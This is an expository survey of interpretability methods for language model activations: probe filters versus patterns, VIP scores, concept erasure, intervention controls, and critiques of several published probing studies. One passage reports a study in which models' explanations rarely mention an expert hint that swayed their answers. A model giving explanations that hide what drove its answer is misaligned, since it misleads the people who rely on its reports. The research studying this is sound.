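Haufe and colleagues call a weight vector a *filter*, because it extracts a score from the data. The corresponding *pattern* describes how the data change with the score. For several scores at once, with the filters as the columns of *W*, the patterns are the columns of

*A* = Σ*W*Σ_t⁻¹,

where Σ is the covariance of the activations and Σ_t is the covariance of the scores. For a single direction this becomes

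*a* = Σ*w* / (variance of the scores),

so each entry of the pattern is proportional to the covariance between that coordinate and the score. In the example, Σ has the rows (10, 9) and (9, 9). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in neuron 1 only.

The filter for a least-squares probe is Σ⁻¹*c*, where *c* is the vector of covariances with the label. Multiplying the filter by Σ gives the pattern, *c*, which is the first PLS direction and, for two classes, the difference of means. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for network activations in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They describe the filter as showing where one can detect a concept, and the pattern as showing where the concept is. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the filter and pattern have the same signs and zeros, and if the coordinates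 also have equal variances, the two are proportional.

Part of a probe's weight vector removes noise, which usually turns the vector away from the line that joins the two class means. A list of the probe's "top neurons" taken from the weights can therefore differ from one taken from the pattern. For the same reason, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* builds the directions for its interventions from average activations instead of probe weights.

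The difference also matters in practice. Fel and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise birds in photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird, and penalised them for relying on the background. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was only about 61 to 63 per cent when the penalty applied to the least-squares direction for the background, but above 94 per cent when it applied to the difference of means. The filter missed much of what the classifier relied on, though the exact pattern was not essential, since directions somewhat closer to the leading principal component worked about equally well.

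Converting to a pattern has two limits. First, the pattern describes the score, so a poor score gives a poor pattern. The first PLS score in the example is neuron 1, noise included, and its pattern is (1, 0.9), the same as its loadings. Second, Fel and colleagues' derivation assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data. If true statements also tend to be shorter, every coordinate that tracks length will appear in the pattern. The conversion therefore removes false alarms caused by noise cancellation but not those caused by confounds.

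### What the chemometric comparisons found

In *Performance of some variable selection methods when multicollinearity is present*, Chong and Jun (2005) tested how well VIP scores identify the relevant variables. They simulated 108 designs 100 times each, with 500 samples and ten relevant variables among a varying number of irrelevant ones. They compared VIP scores with PLS regression coefficients, stepwise regression and the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. They also treated the VIP cut-off as adjustable to the data instead of fixing it at 1.

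They counted a variable as relevant if it had a nonzero coefficient in the equation that generated the response, which limits what such a comparison can show about activations. By that standard neuron 2 is relevant, since its coefficient is −1. The definition suits a factory engineer who wants to know which settings affect the product, but a researcher looking for the neurons that carry a concept needs a measure that excludes neuron 2.

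The *selectivity ratio* is such a measure. One computes the predictions of a validated PLS model and regresses each coordinate on them. The manual page nirs4all-methods' *variable_select_sr* defines the ratio as the variance this regression explains, divided by the variance it leaves over. With *r*ⱼ for the correlation between coordinate *j* and the predictions, that is

SRⱼ = *r*ⱼ² / (1 − *r*ⱼ²).

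The selectivity ratio depends on the same covariances as Haufe and colleagues' pattern, so chemometrics and brain imaging use nearly the same remedy. Unlike VIP scores, selectivity ratios have no fixed average, so they can all be small. Neuron 1's ratio is only 0.11 because nine tenths of its variance is noise.

*Variable importance* (2020) compared the selectivity ratio with a similar index, significance multivariate correlation, on data from liquid chromatography, infrared spectroscopy and nuclear magnetic resonance. The main difference is that the selectivity ratio uses the loadings, while significance multivariate correlation uses the regression vector directly. The selectivity ratio was better for interpretation and for selecting biomarkers. The paper attributes this to the regression vector, which mixes predictive variation with variation unrelated to the response, as in the suppression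 problem.

Prediction accuracy would not have settled the comparison, because selection methods with the same objective mostly predict about equally well, according to *Variable Selection and Redundancy in Multivariate Regression Models* (2022). When many coordinates are redundant, quite different subsets give the same accuracy, so a short list of neurons that predicts truth well may be one of many that do.

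### Predicting activations from concepts

Regressing the activations on several concepts at once can separate a concept from its measured confounds, which a pattern for one label cannot do. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Decodability* with an *encoding probe*, which reverses the usual direction of probing by using ridge regression to predict the activations from a set of known features. They then leave out one group of features, refit the probe, and measure how much less of the activation variance it explains in the test data.

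They applied the method to the text model BERT and to versions of wav2vec2, a model that processes speech. In the basic speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. In the encoding probe, however, leaving out the phonetic features raised the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker's identity. In a version tuned to identify speakers, ordinary probes could still read speech sounds from the top layers, but phonetic features contributed almost nothing to reconstructing those layers. Nearly all the variance there depended on who was speaking.

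The method also addressed an old dispute about whether probes for grammar only detect words. Words contributed more than grammar to the reconstruction, but leaving out the grammatical features made it worse in BERT and in the speech models, even when the regression included word embeddings.

These contributions are shares of variance, so they depend on how much a concept changes the activations. A network could rely heavily on a concept that changes them very little, and an encoding probe would rank that concept near the bottom. Shen and colleagues also caution that a group's contribution depends on the number and richness of its features, and that their results are observational.

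### Renaming the axes

With several components, the analyst also has to choose a set of axes for the subspace before interpreting any of them. The PLS directions in the two-neuron example span the whole plane, so the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same predictions as the axes (1, 1) and (1, −1), even though only the second pair includes an axis that recovers the signal perfectly by itself. An analyst who rotates three truth components until one of them looks like "confidence" has found a convenient description of the subspace, but a significance test of the original fit applies only to the subspace as a whole.

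Lenartowicz and Plisiecki tested whether rotation can recover a planted suppressor. They simulated labels that depended on a main direction and a suppressor, fitted two PLS components, and rotated them with varimax, a standard method that makes each axis depend strongly on a few variables. The second rotated axis had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.29 with the planted suppressor. It still correlated with the label (0.19 to 0.35), and their test of the second component was significant in at least 80 per cent of runs. A real association with the label therefore does not show that an axis is the right direction to name.

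The same pattern may explain a result in Lenartowicz and Plisiecki's word data. In English, Polish and Spanish, one of the later rotated axes contrasted technical words such as "industrial" and "metal" with emotional ones such as "blessings" and "compassion". They read this axis as a correction for groups of words that the main axis weights badly, rather than as a second dimension of feeling. They recommend fixing the rotation target in advance, because the choice affects the names given to the axes but not the predictions.

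### Which coordinates a score is about

VIP scores also depend on the coordinates used to represent the activations, so the same concept in the same network can appear to involve one coordinate or all of them. Rotating unstandardised activations changes the VIP scores but not the PLS predictions. With 4,096 coordinates and a one-component model, one rotation would align the direction with a single axis, giving that axis a VIP score of 64 and all others 0. Another would spread the direction evenly across the axes, giving each a score of exactly 1.

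This hardly matters for wavelengths in a spectrum, because nobody would rotate them. But the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream are largely arbitrary. Each layer reads the stream and writes to it through matrices, so one can rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to compensate. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that this leaves the outputs unchanged. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied random rotations to a model with 200 million parameters, after simplifying its normalisation step, and found that its loss barely changed.

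Models from different training runs also use different coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starting points and found that their residual streams were related by what looked like random rotations. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than predicting the mean would, but after a single fitted rotation it explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. So if coordinate 1,203 has the highest VIP score for truth in one copy, it probably won't in a retrained copy, even if both represent truth in the same way.

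In practice, the coordinates are not completely arbitrary. In a typical layer of Elhage and colleagues' model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, which would be very unlikely if the features lay in random directions. When they trained models with a random rotation between the layers and the stream, the extreme values disappeared from the stream and performance did not drop. They suspect the cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each parameter. As *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains, rotating a network before training and undoing the rotation afterwards makes no difference with plain gradient descent, but gives a different model with Adam. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that researchers had so far described the special coordinates by their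 unusual statistics, not by any function. A high VIP score on one of these coordinates is more likely to reflect its variance than its role.

### Using VIP scores on activations

VIP scores make more sense for the neurons inside a transformer's feed-forward layers, because these layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, so rotating the coordinates would change the computation. Sparse autoencoder features are another reasonable choice. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which writes it back into the activation. Fel and colleagues point out that the encoder vector works as a filter and the decoder vector as a pattern. The decoder vector shows where the feature lies in the residual stream.

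With coordinates of this kind, VIP scores can narrow thousands of candidates to a few dozen for closer study. A sound screen would rank the neurons on one set of prompts, keep those that exceed the permutation threshold, and check whether they rank highly again on prompts with new templates. It would also report each neuron's selectivity ratio. A neuron with a high VIP score and a selectivity ratio near zero is probably a suppressor, while high values on both suggest that the neuron carries the concept or something confounded with it.

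Suppressors should stay on the list of candidates, because the network may cancel noise the same way the probe does. If a later layer computes neuron 1 minus neuron 2, changing neuron 2 will change the output, even though neuron 2 holds no information about the concept. If the later layer uses only neuron 1, changing neuron 2 will have no effect. The activations and labels are identical in both cases, so the weights, patterns, selectivity ratios and VIP scores computed from them are too. Telling the two networks apart requires changing the activations and watching the output, or examining the later layers.

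## Testing whether the model uses the direction

To test whether a network uses a direction, researchers edit an activation, run the later layers on the edited version, and measure how the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT needs properties such as part of speech by erasing them from its activations and measuring how much its word predictions changed. How accurately a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much erasing that property changed the predictions.

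The edit may leave the concept readable elsewhere in the activation, so the output could stay the same even if the model uses the direction. The edit may also disturb something other than the concept, which could change the output even if the model does not use the direction.

### The edits and their formulas

In the table, *h* is the activation under test, *h*ₛ is the activation from another input, *w* is a direction of length 1, and the columns of *U* are several such directions at right angles to one another. An effect counts as evidence that the model uses a direction only if it is larger than the effect of the same edit along matched random directions.

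| Edit | New activation | What an effect means | What no effect means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a direction | *h* − (*w*ᵀ*h*)*w* | The output is sensitive to this direction | Very little, unless a new probe also fails to read the concept |
| Erase a subspace | *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h* | The model needed something in the subspace | The model can manage without what linear probes read at this point |
| Swap a value | *h* + (*w*ᵀ*h*ₛ − *w*ᵀ*h*)*w* | The other input's score moves the answer towards that input's answer | The score alone does not decide the answer, or the change was too small |
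| Shift a value | *h* + α*w* | Movement along the direction can change the answer | The same as for a swap, at the strengths tested |

Swapping also works for a whole subspace, with *h* + *UU*ᵀ(*h*ₛ − *h*). Copying the entire activation from one input to another is called activation patching. A swap uses a score that the network produced for some input, whereas a shift with a large α can push the activation somewhere no input would reach. Removal has a similar problem when the average score is far from zero, because a score of zero is then unusual. Replacing the score with its average avoids this.

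The *refit check* consists of training a new probe on the edited activations after a removal or an erasure, to see whether the edit worked. The old probe is bound to fail because its direction is gone, but if the new one succeeds, the concept is still there for later layers to read.

### Removing one direction leaves the concept readable

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) ran this check on networks that must track a changing state. In the Parity task, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports after each digit whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the *S*₃ task, it reads a series of instructions for rearranging three objects and reports which of the six possible arrangements they are in. In the Dyck task, it reads brackets and reports how deeply they are nested, from 0 to 10.

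Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network on each task, with four runs of each kind. The five were a transformer, two older recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU), and Mamba and Mamba-2, which keep a running memory instead of looking back at earlier tokens. All five use 128-dimensional activations. Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which use 768-dimensional activations.

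For each network, Jiang fitted a logistic regression probe for the current state, removed its direction and fitted a new probe. In the first layer of the Dyck transformer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after. In the last layer of the Parity Mamba, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 trained small networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. Removing all the directions that a multiclass probe uses, instead of just one, made no difference.

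Suppose, for example, that the network stores a label *y* in two coordinates, so that *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads only the first. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the label perfectly from the second coordinate. The network's accuracy collapses if the later layers read the first coordinate and doesn't change if they read the second. The label is still available in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the network needs it.

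Jiang observed both patterns. Removing the probe's direction reduced the networks' accuracy by up to about a third on Dyck, the bracket task, and by between 0 and 4.9 per cent on Parity and *S*₃. The usual interpretation would be that the networks use the direction for Dyck but do not use it for the other two tasks.

### Erasing until no probe succeeds

Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection, the same kind of erasure as in *Amnesic Probing*. Jiang fitted a probe, removed its direction, fitted another probe to what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe beat chance. The removed directions together span the erased subspace. Removing many arbitrary directions can also do damage, so Jiang compared each result with the result of erasing a random subspace of the same dimension.

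This reversed the conclusion about Parity and *S*₃. In nine of the ten combinations of task and small network, erasure removed between 78 and 98 per cent of the accuracy above chance, while erasing random subspaces removed at most 4 per cent. In the pretrained models, erasure on Parity caused a relative loss of 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, against less than 0.03 for random subspaces. An appendix gives larger single-direction losses for two of the small Parity networks (19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer), so the two methods differ less for those networks.

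The reversal is convincing because we know the network uses the label. In these tasks the probe's label is the network's own output, and in most of the small Parity and *S*₃ networks Jiang edited the last layer, which is followed only by a normalisation step and the output layer. The network had to get the label from that activation, yet removing a single direction showed almost no dependence on it. The large losses are less surprising for the same reason, since erasing the answer just before the output was bound to hurt performance. They are weak evidence about a concept such as truth in the middle of a language model.

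The Dyck results are harder to interpret. Erasure reached its limit of 100 directions out of 128, and erasing random subspaces of that size already caused losses of 31 to 64 per cent. With only 32 directions erased, the transformer lost 83 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for a random subspace, and the two Mamba designs lost 56 and 67 per cent, compared with 3 and 1 per cent. The LSTM lost 57 per cent, compared with 28 per cent, which is much weaker evidence.

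In the pretrained models, erasure was often incomplete. Probe accuracy fell to chance within the limit of 256 directions in only 4 of 16 runs, and on Parity the final probes still had average accuracies of 0.54 and 0.64, where chance is 0.5. Jiang therefore treats the losses as lower bounds. The losses also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia.

The method erases only what linear probes can read. Jiang cites work in which an erasure that worked against one nonlinear probe failed against another, so nobody yet has a general way to remove a nonlinear encoding. In one Parity run, removing 23 directions from a Mamba network's last layer left a new probe scoring 0.514 but did not reduce the network's accuracy. Only the normalisation and the output layer came after the edit, so the edited activation must still have contained the answer in a form that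 the probe missed.

### Errors that look like a null result

Removing a direction can also have no effect for reasons unrelated to what the network uses, such as standardisation. Converting weights fitted on standardised coordinates back into a direction in the original space means dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, which gives more relative weight to coordinates that hardly vary. In the pretrained Mamba on Parity, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one. Removing it reduced accuracy by 0.02 per cent, although erasing the whole subspace eliminated nearly all accuracy. Jiang disregards single-direction results when the direction has less than three times the variance of a random one.

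Another error is to read one vector and edit a different one. A Mamba block returns its own output and the residual stream separately, and the activation that passes to the next block is their sum. Using only the residual stream gives a vector that differs from this sum by 31 per cent of its length in the middle of the network and by more than 90 per cent at either end.

The result also depends on which layer is tested. In the fine-tuned Pythia-160M on Dyck, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most harm at layer 7, where performance fell by 30 percentage points. In Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, but removing the direction there lowered performance by less than one point, compared with 46 points at layer 19. Someone who tested only layer 23 would have concluded that the model does not use the direction. When several layers tie for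 the best probe, the choice among them can determine the result. In one small Mamba on Dyck, removing the direction lowered performance by 12 to 14 per cent at one layer where the probe was perfect and had no effect at the next layer.

### Linear erasure means removing the covariance

A concept can be linearly erased all at once, rather than one probe at a time, by removing all of its covariance with the activations. The best linear predictor of a label has the weights Σ⁻¹*c*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and *c* lists the covariance of each coordinate with the label. If every entry of *c* is zero, so are the weights, and the best linear prediction is the same for every input. Any covariance that remains gives some linear predictor an advantage. PLS maximises this same covariance, so the erasure is complete when the maximum is zero.

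*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for doing this with the smallest possible change to the activations. For a label with two classes, it reduces to

*h*′ = *h* − *c* · *w*ᵀ(*h* − μ) / (*w*ᵀ*c*), with *w* = Σ⁻¹*c*,

where μ is the average activation. The edit reads the concept with the CCA weights *w* and subtracts it along the PLS direction *c*. To check that it works, note that the scores *w*ᵀ*h* have covariance *w*ᵀ*c* with the label. The subtracted term therefore has covariance *c*, which cancels the original exactly. If the true label of each input is available, a still smaller edit is possible, which for two classes moves both class means to the overall mean and leaves everything else alone.

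The derivation also shows why Jiang's first edit failed. Removing a unit direction *w* changes the covariance from *c* to *c* − (*w*ᵀ*c*)*w*, which is zero only if *w* is parallel to *c*. The first PLS direction, which for two classes is the difference of means, meets this condition, but probe weights generally do not. In the example with *h* = (*y*, *y*), the PLS direction is (1, 1)/√2, and removing it leaves (0, 0). *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, after whitening, LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-class concept. Iterative projection removed up to 100 directions on Parity, so it could have removed much more than the label. Repeating the Parity test with a one-direction erasure would show how much of the loss came from removing other information.

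In practice, *c* is an estimate. In the earlier example with 100 true and 100 false statements, the estimated difference of means had a cosine similarity of 0.22 with the real one. Removing the estimated direction would reduce the distance between the class means on new statements only from 2 standard deviations to 1.95, so almost all of the concept would remain.

The refit check should train and test the new probe on statements that were not used to compute the erasure. If the erasure is computed from all the statements and the new probe is trained on half of them, the covariances in the two halves have to cancel. The probe then learns the opposite of what holds in the other half and scores below chance there.

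Zero covariance also has limits as a definition. Suppose all false statements score 0 along some direction, while a third of the true ones score 2 and the rest score −1. The class means are equal, so the covariance is zero, but the direction has an AUROC of 0.67 once its sign is reversed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns about this in general and distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each group. If the score along a direction rises with truth in affirmed sentences and falls with truth in negated ones, the two covariances can cancel. An erasure fitted to both kinds of sentence together would then leave the direction in place.

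Other methods, such as RLACE, define erasure by prediction instead of covariance. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as a game between a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and a projection of limited rank chosen to prevent that. Whatever the method, erasing a concept also removes part of anything correlated with it. If true statements in the dataset are shorter, erasing truth also removes some information about length, and the output may change for that reason. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, reduces this problem by preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label.

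### A change through a dormant pathway

In the opposite error, an edit changes the output although the network does not use the concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) showed that swapping values in a subspace can change the output as if a feature had changed, when the effect runs through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation holds a concept, 0 or 1, and the later layers do not use it. The second coordinate is 0 for every input, but changing it would change the output. The direction *w* = (1, 1)/√2 predicts the concept perfectly, because its score is 0 when the concept is 0 and 1/√2 when the concept is 1. Replacing the score of the activation (0, 0) with the score from an input whose concept is 1 gives (½, ½). The second coordinate is now ½, which changes the output through a pathway that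 no real input activates. An observer would wrongly conclude from this change that the network uses the concept.

Copying the whole activation exposes the problem, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. A subspace swap that has a larger effect than copying the full activation is therefore suspect. The difference of means avoids the problem in this example. It is (1, 0), with no dormant part, because the dormant coordinate is constant and so has the same mean for both labels. The risk is greatest for methods that search for the direction with the largest effect on the output, such as distributed alignment search, the main method in the dispute.

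In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion covers even intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it would reject explanations that both sides accept. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The arithmetic of the example is correct whichever side is right, but they disagree about how often such directions arise and how to recognise them. Until that is settled, a successful swap needs supporting evidence from other edits.

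### Which random directions to compare with

We can interpret an edit's effect only by comparing it with the effects of other edits of the same kind. Researchers use three types of random direction for this comparison, and each type rules out different explanations.

| Control | How to draw it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Every direction is equally likely | Any edit at this point changes the output |
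| Covariance-matched | From a normal distribution with the covariance of the activations | Any direction along which the activations vary a lot changes the output |
| Shuffled-label | By the same fitting procedure, with scrambled labels | The fitting procedure finds influential directions whatever the labels |

An isotropic random direction is a weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically about 1/64, so removing it takes away little of that direction. Jiang also used random controls with nearly the same variance as the probe's direction. Removing them lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 per cent in all 32 combinations, so the amount of variance removed does not explain the cases where removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy.

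Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows that even a covariance-matched control can be too lenient. Three language models answered multiple-choice questions and explained their answers. Each question was preceded by a sentence in which an expert recommends a wrong option. The recommendation made the models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation that produced the explanations still used the recommendation.

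On held-out questions, a fitted model of which option the expert had named explained 94 to 97 per cent of the variation between paired activations. Eftekharizadeh removed and swapped values along the corresponding directions and measured how much this changed the first word of the explanation, as a fraction of the change caused by altering the recommendation in the prompt. The largest effect was 0.28 per cent, in Llama-3.2-3B. It was clearly above zero and exceeded the covariance-matched control in all three repetitions, but directions fitted to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of the same effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that a control must produce less than half the effect, so the claim that the model uses these directions failed the test.

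The shuffled-label control may be somewhat too strict. It is fitted to the same activation differences, so its directions still lie where changing a recommendation moves the activations, and some of its effect could come from the recommendation. Eftekharizadeh also notes that scrambling changed which pairs of options appeared together, and describes the comparison as a stress test that does not isolate the identity of the recommended option. Still, an effect that scrambled labels mostly reproduce does not support a claim about what the real labels mean.

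Edits along directions of equal length can differ in size, because removing *w* changes the activation *h* by |*w*ᵀ*h*|, which depends on how far *h* extends along *w*. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shuffled-label edits were 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real ones, so that comparison is fair. The covariance-matched edits were nearly twice as large as the real ones. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, swapping values passed every test that Eftekharizadeh had set, but the real edits were about three times as large as the shuffled-label ones and twelve times as large as the covariance-matched ones, a difference that could explain the result by itself. Reporting the median size of each edit would expose this problem and add only one line to a table.

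### A subspace that restores the answer

Interventions give unusually broad support to the shared subspace that Xu and colleagues found with generalised CCA. Each prompt contained a few descriptions with their matching words, then a new description for the model to name. Xu and colleagues corrupted part of the prompt, which made the correct word less likely, and then restored only the part of the activation that lies in the subspace. This restoration is the subspace swap given above, with the uncorrupted prompt as the source.

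In Llama-3.1 70B with 24 examples, this recovered 91 per cent of the lost log-probability when the descriptions in the examples were corrupted, 88 per cent when the words in the examples were corrupted, and 98 per cent when the new description was corrupted. These recoveries peaked around layers 40 to 42 of 80. Random subspaces of the same dimension recovered far less. Keeping only the part of the activation in the subspace preserved nearly all of the original performance in most layers.

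A random subspace of equal dimension is a weak control, though. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours directions with high variance, and a random subspace holds only an average share of the variance. Restoring most of the variation between prompts would help whether or not the subspace has anything to do with concepts. The same number of leading principal components would be a more demanding comparison.

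Their transfer experiment is better evidence. They took the difference between two concepts in the subspace found with one set of examples, rotated it to fit the subspace found with another set, and added it to an activation from the second set. This shifted the model's preference from one concept's word to the other's almost as much as using the second set's own subspace did, and far more than using random subspaces did. High variance alone would not make the difference between two particular concepts carry over this way.

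### A direction whose removal made things worse

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports a very different result for a direction that looked just as plausible. The study used unfinished sentences in which one of two names appears twice. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be Mary. Early in training, Pythia models go through a phase of favouring the repeated name. At its lowest point, Pythia-160M favoured the correct name in only 31.7 per cent of cases.

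At the second mention of the repeated name, a linear decoder could detect from the activation that the name had appeared before. To test whether this "duplication direction" caused the error, Dahiya and Blondin subtracted it at increasing strength. Accuracy fell, though it should have risen if the direction were the cause.

| Strength of removal | Accuracy | Average advantage of the correct name (in logits) |
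|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.317 | −0.753 |
| 0.5 | 0.297 | −0.807 |
| 1 | 0.290 | −0.859 |
| 2 | 0.270 | −0.954 |
| 4 | 0.230 | −1.072 |

Accuracy stayed roughly the same in control tests with a direction fitted to shuffled labels, a random direction at right angles to the real one, and five other random directions. The effect therefore seems specific to the duplication direction, but its sign is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. If the model uses this information at all, it uses it to reduce the error.

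The evidence against the original explanation is stronger than the evidence for this new one. Dahiya and Blondin tested the direction on the same 300 prompts they used to fit it. At full strength, accuracy dropped by about eight prompts, and most of the decline came at strengths beyond removal. Still, nothing in the table suggests that removing the direction helps.

Dahiya and Blondin found a better candidate for the cause of the error by intervening on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Replacing the outputs of 21 selected heads with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the correct name's advantage by 0.80. When they changed which name these heads read at its first mention, the heads promoted the new name instead. The heads copy whichever name they read, which pushes the model towards the repeated one. A probe for repetition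 had found information that was present in the activations but did not cause the error.

### No effect does not prove no use

Networks often store the same information in more than one direction, and removing one of these directions can then leave the output unchanged even if the network uses it. Suppose *h* = (*y*, *y*), where *y* is 1 or −1, and a later layer checks whether the sum of the two coordinates is positive. Setting either coordinate to zero doesn't change the sign of the sum, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that the layer uses neither. Setting both to zero makes the sum zero for either value of *y*, so the layer can no longer tell the two values apart.

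A transformer may also have copied the information to another token before the edited layer, or a later layer may compute it again from the context. Xu and colleagues found signs of this when they removed their subspace. At the most sensitive layers, the correct word's probability fell by more than 63 per cent, but performance did not collapse, and the effect shrank as they added examples to the prompt. They attribute this to partial redundancy or to pathways that compensate for the loss.

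Removing and shifting can also give conflicting results for the same direction. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave language models causal questions in which the prompt's evidence contradicts common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe read the answer supported by the evidence with about 97 per cent accuracy, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right about half the time.

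To test whether Qwen2.5-7B used this information, Ding and Zhang compared pairs of prompts that differ only in which event is the supposed cause. Removing a small subspace from a late layer reduced the difference between the model's outputs for the two prompts by 96.3 per cent. Removing a random subspace had almost no effect, and LEACE reduced the difference by 21.6 per cent. But shifting activations along the first subspace changed the accuracy of the answers by at most 2.5 percentage points.

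The 96.3 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks because Ding and Zhang built the subspace from the main differences between the activations of paired prompts. Removing it made the two activations nearly identical, and similar activations give similar outputs whatever the differences mean. LEACE, which removes what linearly predicts the label, had a much smaller effect, which suggests that most of the difference between the outputs came from something else. Ding and Zhang describe the shift result as a failure to detect an effect at the sample size and strength they used. When they copied the complete activation from a matching common-sense question, 57 per cent of the previously wrong answers became right, so changing the activation at that layer can change answers. But copying the complete activation so late in the network also transfers most of what determines the other question's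 answer, so this result does not show that the direction caused the change.

Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a failed test as showing only that use is "not established" for the edit, layer, strength and behaviour tested. A stronger negative claim requires three more results. The refit check has to fail at every layer and token from which the network could recover the concept, even with nonlinear probes. An edit of the same size along a direction known to matter has to change the output, which shows that the test could have detected an effect. The confidence interval has to be narrow enough to exclude effects of practical importance. Even then, the result is only an upper limit on how much one behaviour depends on the concept, and the network may use information on a different prompt that it did not use in the test.

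## Two published claims put through the checks

In March 2024, Heinzerling and Inui reported that language models encode facts such as birth years along directions that PLS can find, and that moving an activation along these directions changes the model's answer. In September 2026, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues asked in *Decodability is Not Causality* whether the features that best match a truth probe are the ones a model relies on. Both studies go further than most by testing their directions with interventions, but each leaves several checks undone.

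### Predicting the year a model will give

For each of six properties (birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude), Heinzerling and Inui drew 1,000 well-known people or places from Wikidata and asked each model questions such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?". They used the activation at the last token of the name, 30 per cent of the way through the network, as the input and the model's own answer, right or wrong, as the label. In Llama 2 13B, their largest model, this activation has 5,120 numbers.

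The best R² was at least 0.79 for five of the six properties and 0.43 for elevation. For birth year it was 0.91 with seven components, and four were enough to reach 95 per cent of that. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B did almost as well on birth years (0.90 and 0.89), while Falcon 7B reached 0.75.

The directions pass the prediction check. The scores must come from entities outside the fit, because the elevation score peaked at three components and R² on the fitting data never falls as components are added. Heinzerling and Inui report the component count with the best score and did not use a nested loop, but the bias from choosing among a few counts cannot explain an R² of 0.91. The choice of layer is even less of a concern, because they made it once, from the effect of edits on birth years in Llama 2 7B, and used the same relative depth for every property and model.

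The directions also pass the shuffled-label check, since PLS predicted nothing when the labels were shuffled. It did no better when random vectors replaced the activations. An untrained network would have been a harder test than random vectors, because it still gives each token its own vector, while a random vector holds no information about the name.

Heinzerling and Inui did not run an untrained network or a baseline that sees only the name. A name alone can suggest when someone lived. For example, few readers would guess that Friedrich Georg Wilhelm von Struve, one of their entities, died in 2011. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) measured this effect for historical figures with GloVe word vectors, which predicted the year of death with an R² of 0.50. Within a century, however, the predicted order was almost random (a correlation of 0.05), so nearly all of the R² came from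 telling broad eras apart.

The 0.50 does not apply directly to Heinzerling and Inui's data, because those historical figures go back to antiquity. But early births strongly affect R² there too. Heinzerling and Inui print a random sample of ten people with their birth years, and one man born in 1590 accounts for 71 per cent of the sum of squares. The standard deviation in that sample is 107 years, so an R² of 0.91 would leave a typical error of about 30 years.

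The network as a whole has learned birth years, since an untrained one could not answer 1902 for Karl Popper. The PLS directions may carry the year itself or mostly the era that a name suggests. Computing R² separately within each century would help decide which, and it needs no new activations.

### Moving the answer along one component

To test whether the model uses a single PLS direction, Heinzerling and Inui added multiples of it to the activations of 100 held-out entities per property, in 80 steps from strongly negative to strongly positive. They then measured the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the number in the model's answer. The correlation was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude.

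These values do not follow the R² values. Elevation was the hardest property to predict but among the easiest to move. Longitude was hard to move, perhaps partly because it wraps around at 180 degrees, even though it was easy to predict. The table shows what Llama 2 13B answered for Karl Popper after a shift along each of the first six birth-year components.

| Component | Shift −1 | Shift −0.3 | No shift | Shift 0.5 | Shift 1 | Rank correlation |
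|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1815 | 1883 | 1902 | 1932 | 1941 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1940 | 1955 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1935 | 1980 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1858 | 1887 | 1902 | 1958 | 1980 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1880 | 1882 | 1902 | 1964 | 2012 | 0.98 |
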